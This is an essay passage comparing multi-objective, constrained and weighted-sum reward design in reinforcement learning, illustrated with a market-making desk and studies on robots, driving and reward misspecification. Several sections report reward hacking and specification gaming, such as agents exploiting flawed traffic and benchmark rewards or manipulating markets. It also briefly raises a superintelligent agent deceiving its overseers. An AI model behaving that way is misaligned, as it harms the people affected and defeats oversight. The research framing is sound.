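Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that after they gave a talk in 2015, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They are recalling an opponent's remark, and they give no further context. The remark is easy to defend if it means that choosing an action always involves some overall ranking, and the utility-based approach includes much the same claim about choosing a policy. It is less convincing as an argument against separate rewards, because it doesn't imply that anyone must fix the ranking before training.

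A reader commenting on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, asked whether an agent that calculates a vector of values V and combines them with a function S is just doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective S(V). The reply was that their agent combines the values when it selects an action, not when it receives its reward, and that what to call this is a matter of semantics. The reader still saw two advantages that no single objective could offer, however complicated: people can inspect V, and they can change S while the agent is running.

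The dispute between Silver and colleagues and Vamplew and colleagues is partly about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that solutions to special problems usually don't generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors cover it as well. That is true by definition, but the three multi-objective researchers concede in their post that their methods generally need more computation, increasingly so as objectives are added, and that the available software is less well optimised. They estimated in early 2022 that the field made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

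Vamplew and colleagues also argue that some utilities cannot be expressed as a single number, such as a strict order of priority in which no amount of profit makes up for a loss of safety. Bowling and colleagues can answer that such a goal breaks their continuity condition, because no gamble makes profit and safety exchangeable, but that answer narrows what counts as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose outcomes are always comparable and share a common scale. This restriction doesn't matter to a desk that prices everything in dollars, but it might matter to a hospital or a regulator.

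Vamplew and colleagues draw another argument from biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which work on different time scales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but it produced creatures with many objectives. Supporters of a single reward can also cite this, since one overall criterion was evidently enough to produce the drives. In the AIhub interview, Sutton says that reward is enough to specify the problem, "not for the solution", which leaves room for an agent that keeps separate values internally. Vamplew and colleagues accept that such an agent might arise from a single reward, but think it more practical to build in the separate objectives than to wait for the agent to discover them. That seems sensible for a market maker whose designer already has figures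 for both profit and inventory.

### Safety

To illustrate how a simple reward could lead to general intelligence, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues see a danger in this example and compare it to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource.

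Their more ordinary example, a smart electricity grid, is closer to trading. Software agents might buy and sell the green energy that households produce. The agents could earn the most reward by manipulating the market or submitting bluff bids, but society wouldn't accept that. A market maker rewarded only for profit could similarly learn to mislead other traders by placing and cancelling orders.

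These examples show the danger of leaving something out of the reward, which can also happen when an agent has several rewards. A market maker with separate rewards for profit and inventory, and nothing about manipulation, is no safer in this respect than one with a weighted sum of the two. A designer who has thought of manipulation can subtract a penalty for it from a single reward.

The remaining claim is that people make fewer mistakes when they specify objectives separately. Vamplew and colleagues believe that this is typically easier than designing one reward that captures everything. In the post, they report that on some problems in their work on avoiding side effects, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely was much harder and slower than tuning a multi-objective one. This evidence is directly relevant, but it comes from proponents of the method, who give no figures there.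 Smith and colleagues, who also favour several objectives, hope that each will act as a check on the others. But they warn that adding objectives quickly multiplies the possible combinations, so the agent's behaviour may not become easier to predict. They also warn that badly calibrated scales could let one objective dominate the rest.

Vamplew and colleagues also want an agent to recognise when it doesn't know which trade-off people would want. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a responsible person or shut down safely, or, if there is no time for either, make a decision and report it for review. A single-reward agent can also stop when its estimates are uncertain, but it can't tell from its one value whether the uncertainty is about what will happen or what people would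 prefer. Vamplew and colleagues concede that none of this guarantees control of far more capable systems, since a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers.

Even a separate reward for avoiding manipulation doesn't rule it out if the utility function is a weighted sum. With any finite weight, a large enough profit outweighs the penalty, but a desk that must obey the law cannot manipulate the market however large the profit.

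## The case for limits and priorities instead of weights

People state many requirements as limits, such as a ban on market manipulation. A risk manager may know that the desk can hold 500 shares on average, but not how much profit a hundred shares are worth. A motor's data sheet gives the maximum torque, but not how much torque a given gain in speed is worth. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, observe that robots almost always have constraints on their movement, such as limits on joint velocity and acceleration. They treat constraints and multi-objective rewards as separate obstacles to using reinforcement learning in practice. Supporters of limits argue that designers should state the requirements they know and let training find the weights.

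### How a limit becomes a weight

A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximise and one or more costs, each with a limit. A cost is anything the agent should keep low, such as inventory. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, Jₖ(π) its expected total of cost k, and dₖ the limit on that cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

The Lagrangian method turns this into a single quantity:

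L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λₖ (Jₖ(π) − dₖ)

Each λₖ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on one cost that cannot fall below zero. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure that repeats three steps:

1. The agent trains with an ordinary algorithm on the reward minus each cost times its current multiplier.
2. The program measures how far each cost is above or below its limit.
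3. If a cost is above its limit, its multiplier rises in proportion to the excess. If the cost is below, the multiplier falls in proportion to the slack.

Suppose the market maker from the earlier example must keep its average inventory at or below 5 (in hundreds of shares). The multiplier starts at 0, rises by 0.1 for each unit above the limit and falls by 0.1 for each unit below it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent finds the best of policies A, B, C and D in every round.

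| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Inventory | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | 8 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | A | 8 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | B | 2 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | A | 8 | +0.3 |

From then on the agent alternates between A and B. An equal mix of the two has an average profit of 8 and an average inventory of 5, exactly at the limit. With smaller steps the multiplier settles near 2/3, where A and B tie: 10 − 8 × 2/3 and 6 − 2 × 2/3 both come to about 4.67. This is the charge of $667 per hundred shares at which the desk switched from A to B in the previous section, but here nobody had to supply it. (The mix earns more than C's 7.5 with the same average inventory, though it is no use to a desk that cannot hold 800 shares on any day.)

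The multiplier also shows how much profit the limit costs the desk. If the risk manager raises the limit to 6, the desk can run A two-thirds of the time, and its profit rises from 8 to 8.67. Each extra hundred shares allowed is worth $667 a day.

However, knowing the final weight isn't enough to trade well. At 2/3, A, B and every mix of them score the same, so an agent trained on that weight might always choose A and break the limit. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. They add the multipliers to the agent's state and keep updating them while the agent runs, and they prove that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy. A desk's agent would learn how to trade at every charge for inventory. After a run of days above the limit,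 the charge would rise and the agent would hedge more.

A limit on the average still permits bad days, so a desk may instead want a chance constraint, such as exceeding 500 shares on at most 5% of days, or a limit on the average of the worst 5% of days, which traders call conditional value at risk. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) handles both by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state and reducing the reward when the agent breaks the limit. The agent can then trade more cautiously if it has used most of its allowance by noon.

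The size of the penalty matters too. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts its bounded penalty with the infinite one that Sootla and colleagues used in 2022. An infinite penalty is meant to keep the agent within the limit with probability one, as a legal ban requires. The bounded penalty makes it possible to prove how much reward the agent loses, and how far it exceeds its limits, while it learns.

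### Limits against hand-tuned penalties

Roy and colleagues tested both approaches on a video-game character that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. For the reward-engineering version, they subtracted a penalty for each lapse and tried seven sizes of each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, the character followed the rule at all seven penalty sizes and also navigated well at many of them. With the marker and lava rules, 2 of the 49 combinations led it to follow both rules and navigate well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations produced a character that followed every rule and navigated well.

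They then wrote the rules as limits. Each cost is 1 when the character breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so each limit is the share of the time the character may break that rule. The character learned the task under any one limit. Under five limits at once it obeyed them all but never learned to reach the goal.

Roy and colleagues scale the multipliers so that the weights on the limits and the main reward add up to 1. This helps to explain the failure, because limits that the agent still breaks can take nearly all the weight. To fix this, they added a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The multiplier on this constraint can also become the weight on the main reward, which keeps the goal from getting too little weight. With this addition, the character reached its goal and stayed within all five limits.

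The comparison favors limits, but it is uneven. Each run with fixed penalties lasted 3 million steps, while the run with five limits lasted 10 million. An engineer would also adjust the penalties after each result instead of trying a fixed grid, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge can reduce the work. Still, the 343 fixed-penalty runs used more than a billion steps in total and produced nothing usable.

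Roy and colleagues scale the multipliers because a limit may be impossible to meet. In one test, they required the character never to touch the ground, and without scaling, the multiplier grew until learning collapsed. A market maker with an inventory limit of 1 would have the same problem. Even B holds 2, so the multiplier would rise every round. Scaling keeps training stable, but a person still has to notice that the limit is impossible and relax it.

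In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) applied limits to walking robots. They report that engineers often design ten or more reward terms for such a robot and often spend several months tuning them. Their controller has three rewards, for following a commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven limits cover the rest, including joint angles, joint torques, slipping feet and the height of each step. Several limits are in metres or metres per second, and software can read the motor limits from the robot's description file.

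Kim and colleagues consider Lagrangian training sensitive to its settings and often unstable, so they use a logarithmic barrier instead. The agent maximises

J(π) + Σ log(dₖ − Jₖ(π)) / t

The logarithm drops steeply as a cost approaches its limit. Its derivative gives the cost an effective weight of 1 / (t × slack). With t = 100, the weight is 0.01 when the slack is 1 and rises to 1 when the slack shrinks to 0.01. The weight therefore still adjusts itself, but it grows before the agent reaches the limit, while a Lagrange multiplier grows only after the agent has broken it. An untrained robot usually starts outside several limits, where the logarithm is undefined, so Kim and colleagues loosen those limits to just above the current cost and tighten them as the robot improves.

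One design exercise started with a simulated robot rewarded only for speed and low torque. An engineer then had to stop its body from hitting things, stop its feet from slipping and make it trot.

| | Added penalties | Added limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 9 | 3 |
| Speed reward | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Foot slip (m/s) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deviation from the trot | 0.03 | 0.024 |

Both versions eliminated unwanted contact. With penalties, the engineer had to raise the contact coefficient from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 before the contact stopped, and a strong penalty on slipping made the robot slower. With limits, the engineer's first guess for each one worked. This is one example from people who advocate limits, so the ratio of nine rounds to three may not be typical.

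A fuller comparison, on a four-legged robot called Raibo, tested a controller with limits against a carefully tuned controller with twelve reward terms. At first the controller with limits followed velocity commands less accurately, with an average error of 0.498 against 0.359. Kim and colleagues then gave it the same kind of tracking reward as the other controller and retuned the coefficients. Its error fell to 0.367, and it used slightly less torque. Limits therefore matched the engineered reward on Raibo but did not beat it, and they still needed some reward tuning.

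The advantage appeared when Kim and colleagues retrained both controllers, with the same settings, for Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs. The controller trained on the twelve-term reward walked poorly because the sizes of the reward's terms had changed with the robot, while the version with limits walked well. Its error rose from 0.367 to 0.547 with the retuned reward, however.

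These limits are not guarantees. Kim and colleagues allow most of the undesirable events to happen up to 2.5% of the time, because a limit of zero is hard to satisfy when chance plays a part. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo exceeded its joint torque limit 0.2% of the time, well within the allowance.

### Putting objectives in order

Designers who know which objective matters most, but have no limit in mind, can use a lexicographic ordering, in which a later objective counts only when policies tie on the earlier ones. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this as a series of filters. The first filter keeps the policies that are best on the top objective, or within a chosen tolerance of the best. The next keeps the best of those on the second objective, and so on.

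Exact ties are rare, so the choice of tolerance matters. If low inventory comes first with no tolerance, only B passes the filter, and profit has no influence. With a tolerance of 3, B and C both pass, and C is chosen because its profit is higher.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering replaces the tolerance with a minimum level for every objective except the last. *gTLO* (2022) explains that the agent cuts off each value at its threshold before comparing actions, so actions that reach the threshold tie on that objective. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same cut-off for driving in cities. If the market maker sets a threshold of −5 on minus inventory, B's score falls from −2 to −5. B then ties with C, and the market maker chooses C for its higher profit.

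The cut-off gives no credit for doing better than a threshold requires. A hypothetical policy with a profit of 7.4 and an inventory of 1 would lose to C over $100 a day, even though it holds 400 fewer shares. An unreachable threshold causes the opposite problem, because the agent never satisfies its top priority and so ignores the lower ones. If the desk demands an inventory of 1, none of the original policies meets the threshold, and B wins because its inventory is the lowest. A policy with an inventory of 2.1 and a profit of 9 would still lose to B.

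Thresholds also fit poorly with Q-learning. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out that the Bellman equation, the basis of the Q-learning update, does not apply to earlier lexicographic methods. Those methods therefore have no theoretical guarantees and may never reach the goal. One difficulty is that a value function covers only future rewards and costs, so an agent that has used most of its daily allowance by noon applies the full threshold again to the afternoon, unless its state includes the running total. Tercan and Prabhu propose practical fixes and an alternative that improves the policy directly.

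A designer can also enforce a priority with a learned multiplier. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) does this for exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses help in games where points are rare, but distract the agent where points are easy to find. Chen and colleagues require the agent to score as many points as the best policy trained on points alone. Nobody knows that score in advance, so they train a second policy on points and compare the two. If the agent with the bonus falls behind, the weight on points rises. They report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

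### From target levels to weights in finance

Zhao, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *AlphaPareto*, use minimum levels in a search for formulas that predict stock returns. Their agent writes each formula one symbol at a time, and a linear model combines the 10 or 20 most useful ones into a single forecast. The agent receives four rewards:

- the average correlation between the forecasts and the stocks' returns over the next 20 days, known as the information coefficient (IC)
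- the stability of the stock rankings over time
- how well the rankings survive random noise
- the diversity of the formulas

For a set of 800 large Chinese stocks, Zhao and colleagues set the minimum levels at 0.085, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.80. The program then finds the weights λ, none of them negative, that maximise

−log E[exp(λ · r)] + λ · c

Here r is the vector reward, c is the vector of minimum levels, λ · r is the weighted sum of the rewards, and E is an average over recent experience. The first term pushes down the weight on a reward when the agent already earns plenty of it. The second term pushes up the weights on objectives with high minimum levels.

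Suppose there is only one reward, and it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. The formula gives a weight of 0 for any target of 0.5 or less, about 1.39 for a target of 0.8, and about 2.20 for a target of 0.9. A target above 1 is impossible to reach, so the best weight is infinite, much like the runaway multiplier in the video game. The agent trains on the weighted sum of its rewards, and the program recalculates the weights from recent rewards whenever it updates the policy.

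On the 800 stocks, AlphaPareto had an average IC of 5.70% in the test year, against 4.92% for a version with equal weights. But equal weights are easy to beat here because the IC target is only about a tenth the size of the other targets. A 10% improvement in IC therefore adds about a tenth as much to the total as a 10% improvement in diversity. An engineer would normally put the rewards on similar scales before adding them.

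AlphaPareto also gives the agent a language model's summary of the formulas found so far. Without that summary, the agent with four rewards reached 5.54% on the 800 stocks, while an agent rewarded only for IC reached 5.07%. The four-reward agent also did better on the 300 largest stocks (3.99% against 3.69%) and on the whole market (9.63% against 8.44%). Each figure averages five training runs, all tested on the same year. The 0.47-point gap on the 800 stocks is smaller than the typical variation between runs, so the evidence that several rewards improve prediction is encouraging but modest.

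### What the designer still has to choose

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that minimum levels still express subjective preferences, but in each objective's own units. The designer must also decide which objective to maximise and which to limit. A desk that maximises profit with inventory capped at 5 gets the mix of A and B, but one that minimises inventory with a profit of at least 6 gets B.

Good limits can be hard to guess. Roy and colleagues mention experiments with simulated robots in which researchers first had to train an agent without limits to learn the normal range of the quantity they wanted to limit. Limits on how often something happens are easier to set, because a figure like 1% of the time is easy to understand, but someone still has to decide how many shares count as too many.

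Roy (2024) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that no method of specifying rewards suits every application. He uses constraints for game characters, whose designers can say how the characters should behave. For drug discovery, he uses a multi-objective method that explores the whole range of trade-offs between a molecule's properties.

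The same distinction applies within a trading desk. The desk can use a regulator's position limit as given. An internal limit of 500 shares is a choice, and lowering it to 400 would cost the market maker in the example another $667 a day. To know that before choosing a limit, a risk manager has to see results for several limits, just as with weights.

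## Can designers set the weights in advance?

A designer who uses a weighted sum has to decide how much of one sub-goal is worth giving up for another before seeing any results. This is hard because behaviour often does not change in proportion to the weights, but stays almost the same over a wide range of them and then changes a great deal at once.

### How behaviour responds to a weight

In the market-making example, let w be the weight on profit and 1 − w the weight on minus inventory. The three policies on the front then score:

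- A: 10w − 8(1 − w) = 18w − 8
- B: 6w − 2(1 − w) = 8w − 2
- C: 7.5w − 5(1 − w) = 12.5w − 5

A and B tie at w = 0.6, where both score 2.8 and C scores 2.5. B is the best policy below 0.6 and A is the best above it, the same switch the desk made at a charge of $667 per hundred shares. A designer could raise w from 0 to 0.59 and see no change, then raise it to 0.61 and see inventory go from 2 to 8 and profit from 6 to 10. A and B also score almost the same near the jump (2.98 and 2.88 at w = 0.61), so a small error in learning can decide which one the agent adopts. A front with more policies may have smaller jumps, but the designer doesn't know where they are before training.

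Hayes and colleagues similarly note that doubling the reward for a power plant's output need not double the output, because the relationship between weights and outcomes may be non-linear. If the market maker's weight on inventory stays at 1, doubling the weight on profit from 0.5 to 1 changes neither profit nor inventory, because B remains the best policy. Doubling it again, to 2, raises profit by two-thirds and quadruples inventory. No weight doubles B's profit, because no available policy earns 12.

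The weights also depend on the units. If the programmer counts inventory in single shares instead of hundreds, the jump moves from 0.6 to about 0.993. If inventory stays in hundreds but profit is in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the jump moves to about 0.0015. Equal weights imply a different exchange rate between profit and inventory in each case, so they are not neutral.

A weight's effect also depends on how often each reward arrives. Suppose a market maker earns $10 whenever it completes a purchase and a sale, and receives a penalty of 0.01 per share held at every step. With one-minute steps, the penalty for holding 100 shares for an hour is 60. With ten-second steps it is 360, although the trades, the earnings and the weight are the same.

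A small reward that arrives at every step can outweigh a large one that arrives rarely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can collect a large reward M at its goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer also rewards an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent can average M/20 a step by staying there. This is more than it would average by going on to the goal, so it never finishes the task.

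### Experiments that vary the weights

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied a weight systematically on four simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and making a humanoid walk. They mixed each task's own reward with the number of safety constraints the agent satisfied at that step:

(1 − α) × task reward + α × constraints satisfied

In one experiment, two learning algorithms trained for 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds. As α, the weight on constraints, rose, the agents soon began to satisfy the constraints, but raising it too far quickly hurt task performance. The same α can also put different emphasis on constraints in different robots, because an agent with five constraints can earn up to 5 per step for satisfying them, while an agent with three can earn only 3.

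In some other tasks, the exact weights matter much less. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) trained agents to control the circulation of a heated fluid, with extra penalties for uneven or jerky control. Increasing the weight on spatial smoothness a hundredfold reduced roughness by a factor of three, from 0.729 to 0.245, and the overall outcome depended little on the exact weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports something similar for simulated arm movements. Varying the weight on distance to the target across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference when effort was not penalized, but when it was, a weight that was too large made the agent fail the task.

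The likely reason is how strongly the sub-goals conflict. Smoothing the control signal doesn't have to interfere much with the main task, but an arm can't reach anything without effort. Profit and inventory conflict strongly in the market-making example, so a trading desk shouldn't expect the same tolerance.

A good weight can also stop working when an engineer changes something else. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), a weight of 1 was the best fixed weight at one step size, but its result fell to 55.6% when the step size was four times as large. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest. The paper's alternative, which ranks the objectives by priority, used one setting throughout and matched or beat the best fixed weight every time. The paper claims no significant advantage in average success, only less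 sensitivity and more repeatable results.

### How designers choose, and how they go wrong

Designers mostly choose weights by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The eight research teams that told them how they had designed their rewards had all started with a weighted sum and adjusted it until the agent drove acceptably.

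Knox and colleagues then tested the reward functions without training any agents. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both cars' total reward under nine of the functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashes the higher total.

They also calculated how many kilometres a car must drive per crash for driving to score as well as staying parked. In a hypothetical example, a reward gives 1 for a completed 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash halfway. Driving and parking break even at 100 completed trips per crash, or 1,005 km including the half trip. A car that crashes every 1,100 km therefore scores better than a parked one, even though the crash penalty is a hundred times the reward for a trip.

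By this measure, none of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

One defence of these low penalties is that an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty for crashing is too high. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true level as the agent improves. Designers use the same weight to express how bad a crash is and to help the agent learn, but a weight that works well for learning may be far too low to reflect what people want.

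For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues had 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design rewards for a very small task. An agent on a grid has to keep itself fed, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The final rewards made the right behaviour optimal 83% of the time when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners.

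One participant gave the agent a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking of states looks reasonable. Most participants (83%) ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

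Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 rewards for the same task with Q-learning and ranked them by how well the agent did. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. With one reward, the agent was fed for 5,000 to 20,000 of its 400,000 training steps at 0.99, but for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. Weights tuned for one algorithm may therefore need retuning for another.

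The task has only one true goal, staying fed, so these results concern how hard it is to choose reward numbers in general, not how to trade off profit against inventory. They also weaken the simple case for separate objectives, because an agent with separate rewards still needs suitable learning settings. If it learns badly, the Pareto front it offers the user will be wrong too.

Two follow-ups gave designers better feedback. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) score a reward by comparing its rankings of pairs of outcomes with a human expert's. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so a reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on 3 scores (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. In a study of 11 practitioners on the same food-and-water task, participants picked a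 reward that worked 41% more often when they had access to this score.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The standard weights in this task differ greatly in size, so equal weights don't work. One group could see the total reward for each example flight, and the other could also see the agreement score. Agents trained on the second group's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the first group's.

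The groups had five and six people, so the size of this gap is very uncertain. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 points, as it would if one person's weights always worked and the other four people's never did. The score improved the result much more than it reduced the work, since participants still adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it, compared with 50 times without it.

### Wrong weights, missing objectives and bad measures

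A reward can fail because its weights are wrong, because it leaves an objective out, or because it measures an objective badly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built examples of all of these. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and scored the results with the reward they really cared about. (They sort the flaws a little differently, and count a missing objective as one way of describing the goal wrongly.)

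Keeping objectives separate helps most when the weights are wrong. In one traffic simulation, the intended reward covered commuting time and acceleration. An agent trained on a flawed version, which penalised lane changes too little, did worse on the intended reward. If the designer had kept the lane-change penalty separate, a user could have seen that the agent changed lanes too often and chosen another policy. Some multi-objective agents also let the user change the weights after training.

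Separating the objectives doesn't add one that the designer left out, as the example of market manipulation showed. In the COVID simulation, the agent set the level of social distancing, and the intended reward covered public health, the economy and political cost. When Pan and colleagues left out political cost, agents with larger neural networks learned to impose strict rules before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it would have been politically unpopular. A Pareto front of health against economic cost would include such policies without showing the user that they would be unpopular.

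Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that people who train an agent on one metric often discover other metrics they need to maintain. They recommend reporting each component of the reward separately, which helps people notice when a known objective gets worse.

A badly measured objective can be harder to spot than a missing one, because the report includes a figure for it. In another traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues replaced commuting time with average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but the stopped car made no progress. Even if the designer had kept speed and acceleration as separate objectives, the policy with the highest average speed would still have been on the Pareto front.

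The same thing can happen to a market maker. Its inventory objective might be the signed daily average, as in Fernández Vicente's results, where stock held and stock owed cancel out. In that case, no weight on the objective stops the agent from building up large positions that offset each other over the day, and every point on the Pareto front of profit against this average misleads the risk manager. Measuring the size of the position at each step fixes the problem, and it works equally well with a single reward.

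In Pan and colleagues' tests, only one of the four rewards with wrong weights lowered the true score, compared with four of the five with other flaws. This suggests that separate objectives address the less dangerous kind of error. Nine hand-made examples aren't enough to establish this, though, because the harm from a wrong weight depends on how wrong it is. With longer training, the true score also fell for one of the three apparently harmless rewards, an Atari reward that put too little weight on smooth movement.

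### Can a program find the weights?

One counterargument is that designers don't need to choose weights by hand, because software can put the rewards on a common scale or search for good weights automatically.

Normalisation solves the problem of units. If a program rescales profit and inventory so that the worst value on the front becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, it no longer matters whether the programmer counted shares or hundreds of shares. A now scores 1 on profit and 0 on inventory, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.375 and 0.5. But the jump between A and B remains. It has only moved from a weight of 0.6 to 0.5, so A and B tie when the weights are equal.

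Normalisation also sets an exchange rate between profit and inventory that the desk did not choose. Here, with equal weights, the $4,000 between the highest and lowest profit counts as much as the 600 shares between the highest and lowest inventory, or $667 per hundred shares. Adding a policy that the desk would never use, with a profit of $11,000 and an inventory of 2,000 shares, widens the ranges to $5,000 and 1,800 shares. The rate falls to $278 per hundred shares, and the desk's choice changes because A now beats B by 0.73 to 0.5.

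Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues prove that multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. This scaling may help an algorithm learn, but it can't correct the balance between sub-goals.

An automated search for weights needs a score to maximize. The desk could use profit minus $667 per hundred shares, but only if it already knows its exchange rate. Without that rate, there is no score for ranking A against B. Search is more useful when there is a clear measure of success that is hard to learn from directly, as with a robot that either presses a button or doesn't.

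*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that automate reward design. A large language model writes several reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises them based on the results. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, with diminishing returns. According to the paper, rewards found this way can outperform those written by hand, so automation is a good option for tasks with a clear score.

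The same paper shows what happens when the score is flawed. In a simulation of robots that assist patients, one agent learned to scratch an itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The agent did badly on the benchmark's separate reward for patients' preferences. Scoring preferences separately exposed the problem, but only because someone had already thought to include them.

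In one study of humanoid robot tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. Two of the study's authors watched the videos and judged the movement unnatural in all nine. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that made the robots hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The benchmark therefore measured walking and crawling poorly, and a better search would only have exploited that flaw more efficiently.

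A program can also learn the reward from people's choices instead of using a fixed score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues turned their agreement score into a training method that adjusts a reward until it ranks pairs of flights as the expert does. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, the method matched or beat the usual way of learning from preferences. It suits a risk manager who can compare trading days but can't state a weight.

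Learning a reward from an expert's comparisons still relies on the right measurements. In the tuning study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues assume that the eight given features are enough to describe the goal. They prove that the learned reward will match the expert's preferences, assuming that the program can represent at least one reward that agrees with every comparison. That assumption fails if the program can represent only weighted sums of average profit and average inventory and a risk manager prefers C to both A and B, because no weight puts C first.

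## Can a weighted sum express every trade-off?

A risk manager who prefers policy C cannot get it by maximizing a weighted sum of profit and inventory. With weight w on profit and 1 − w on minus inventory, C beats B only if w is above about 0.67 and beats A only if w is below about 0.55, so no weight does both. C comes closest at w = 0.6, where A and B tie and C scores 0.3 less.

On a graph of profit against minus inventory, C lies below the straight line from A to B. At an inventory of 5, C earns a profit of 7.5, while the line is at 8. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler towards the policies from the top right until it touches one. The ruler always touches A, B or both before it reaches C, so no choice of weights selects C.

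*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) describes the inability to reach some trade-offs as a fundamental limitation of weighted sums. In Deep Sea Treasure, one of the paper's test problems, a submarine chooses among ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. The best route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, but the front curves inwards along its whole length. A weighted sum can therefore pick only the nearest treasure or the most valuable one, not any of the eight in between.

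### Mixing policies

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that C isn't worth having. As in the Lagrangian example, a desk that tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B averages a profit of 8 with the same average inventory as C. C is therefore dominated if the desk is allowed to mix policies.

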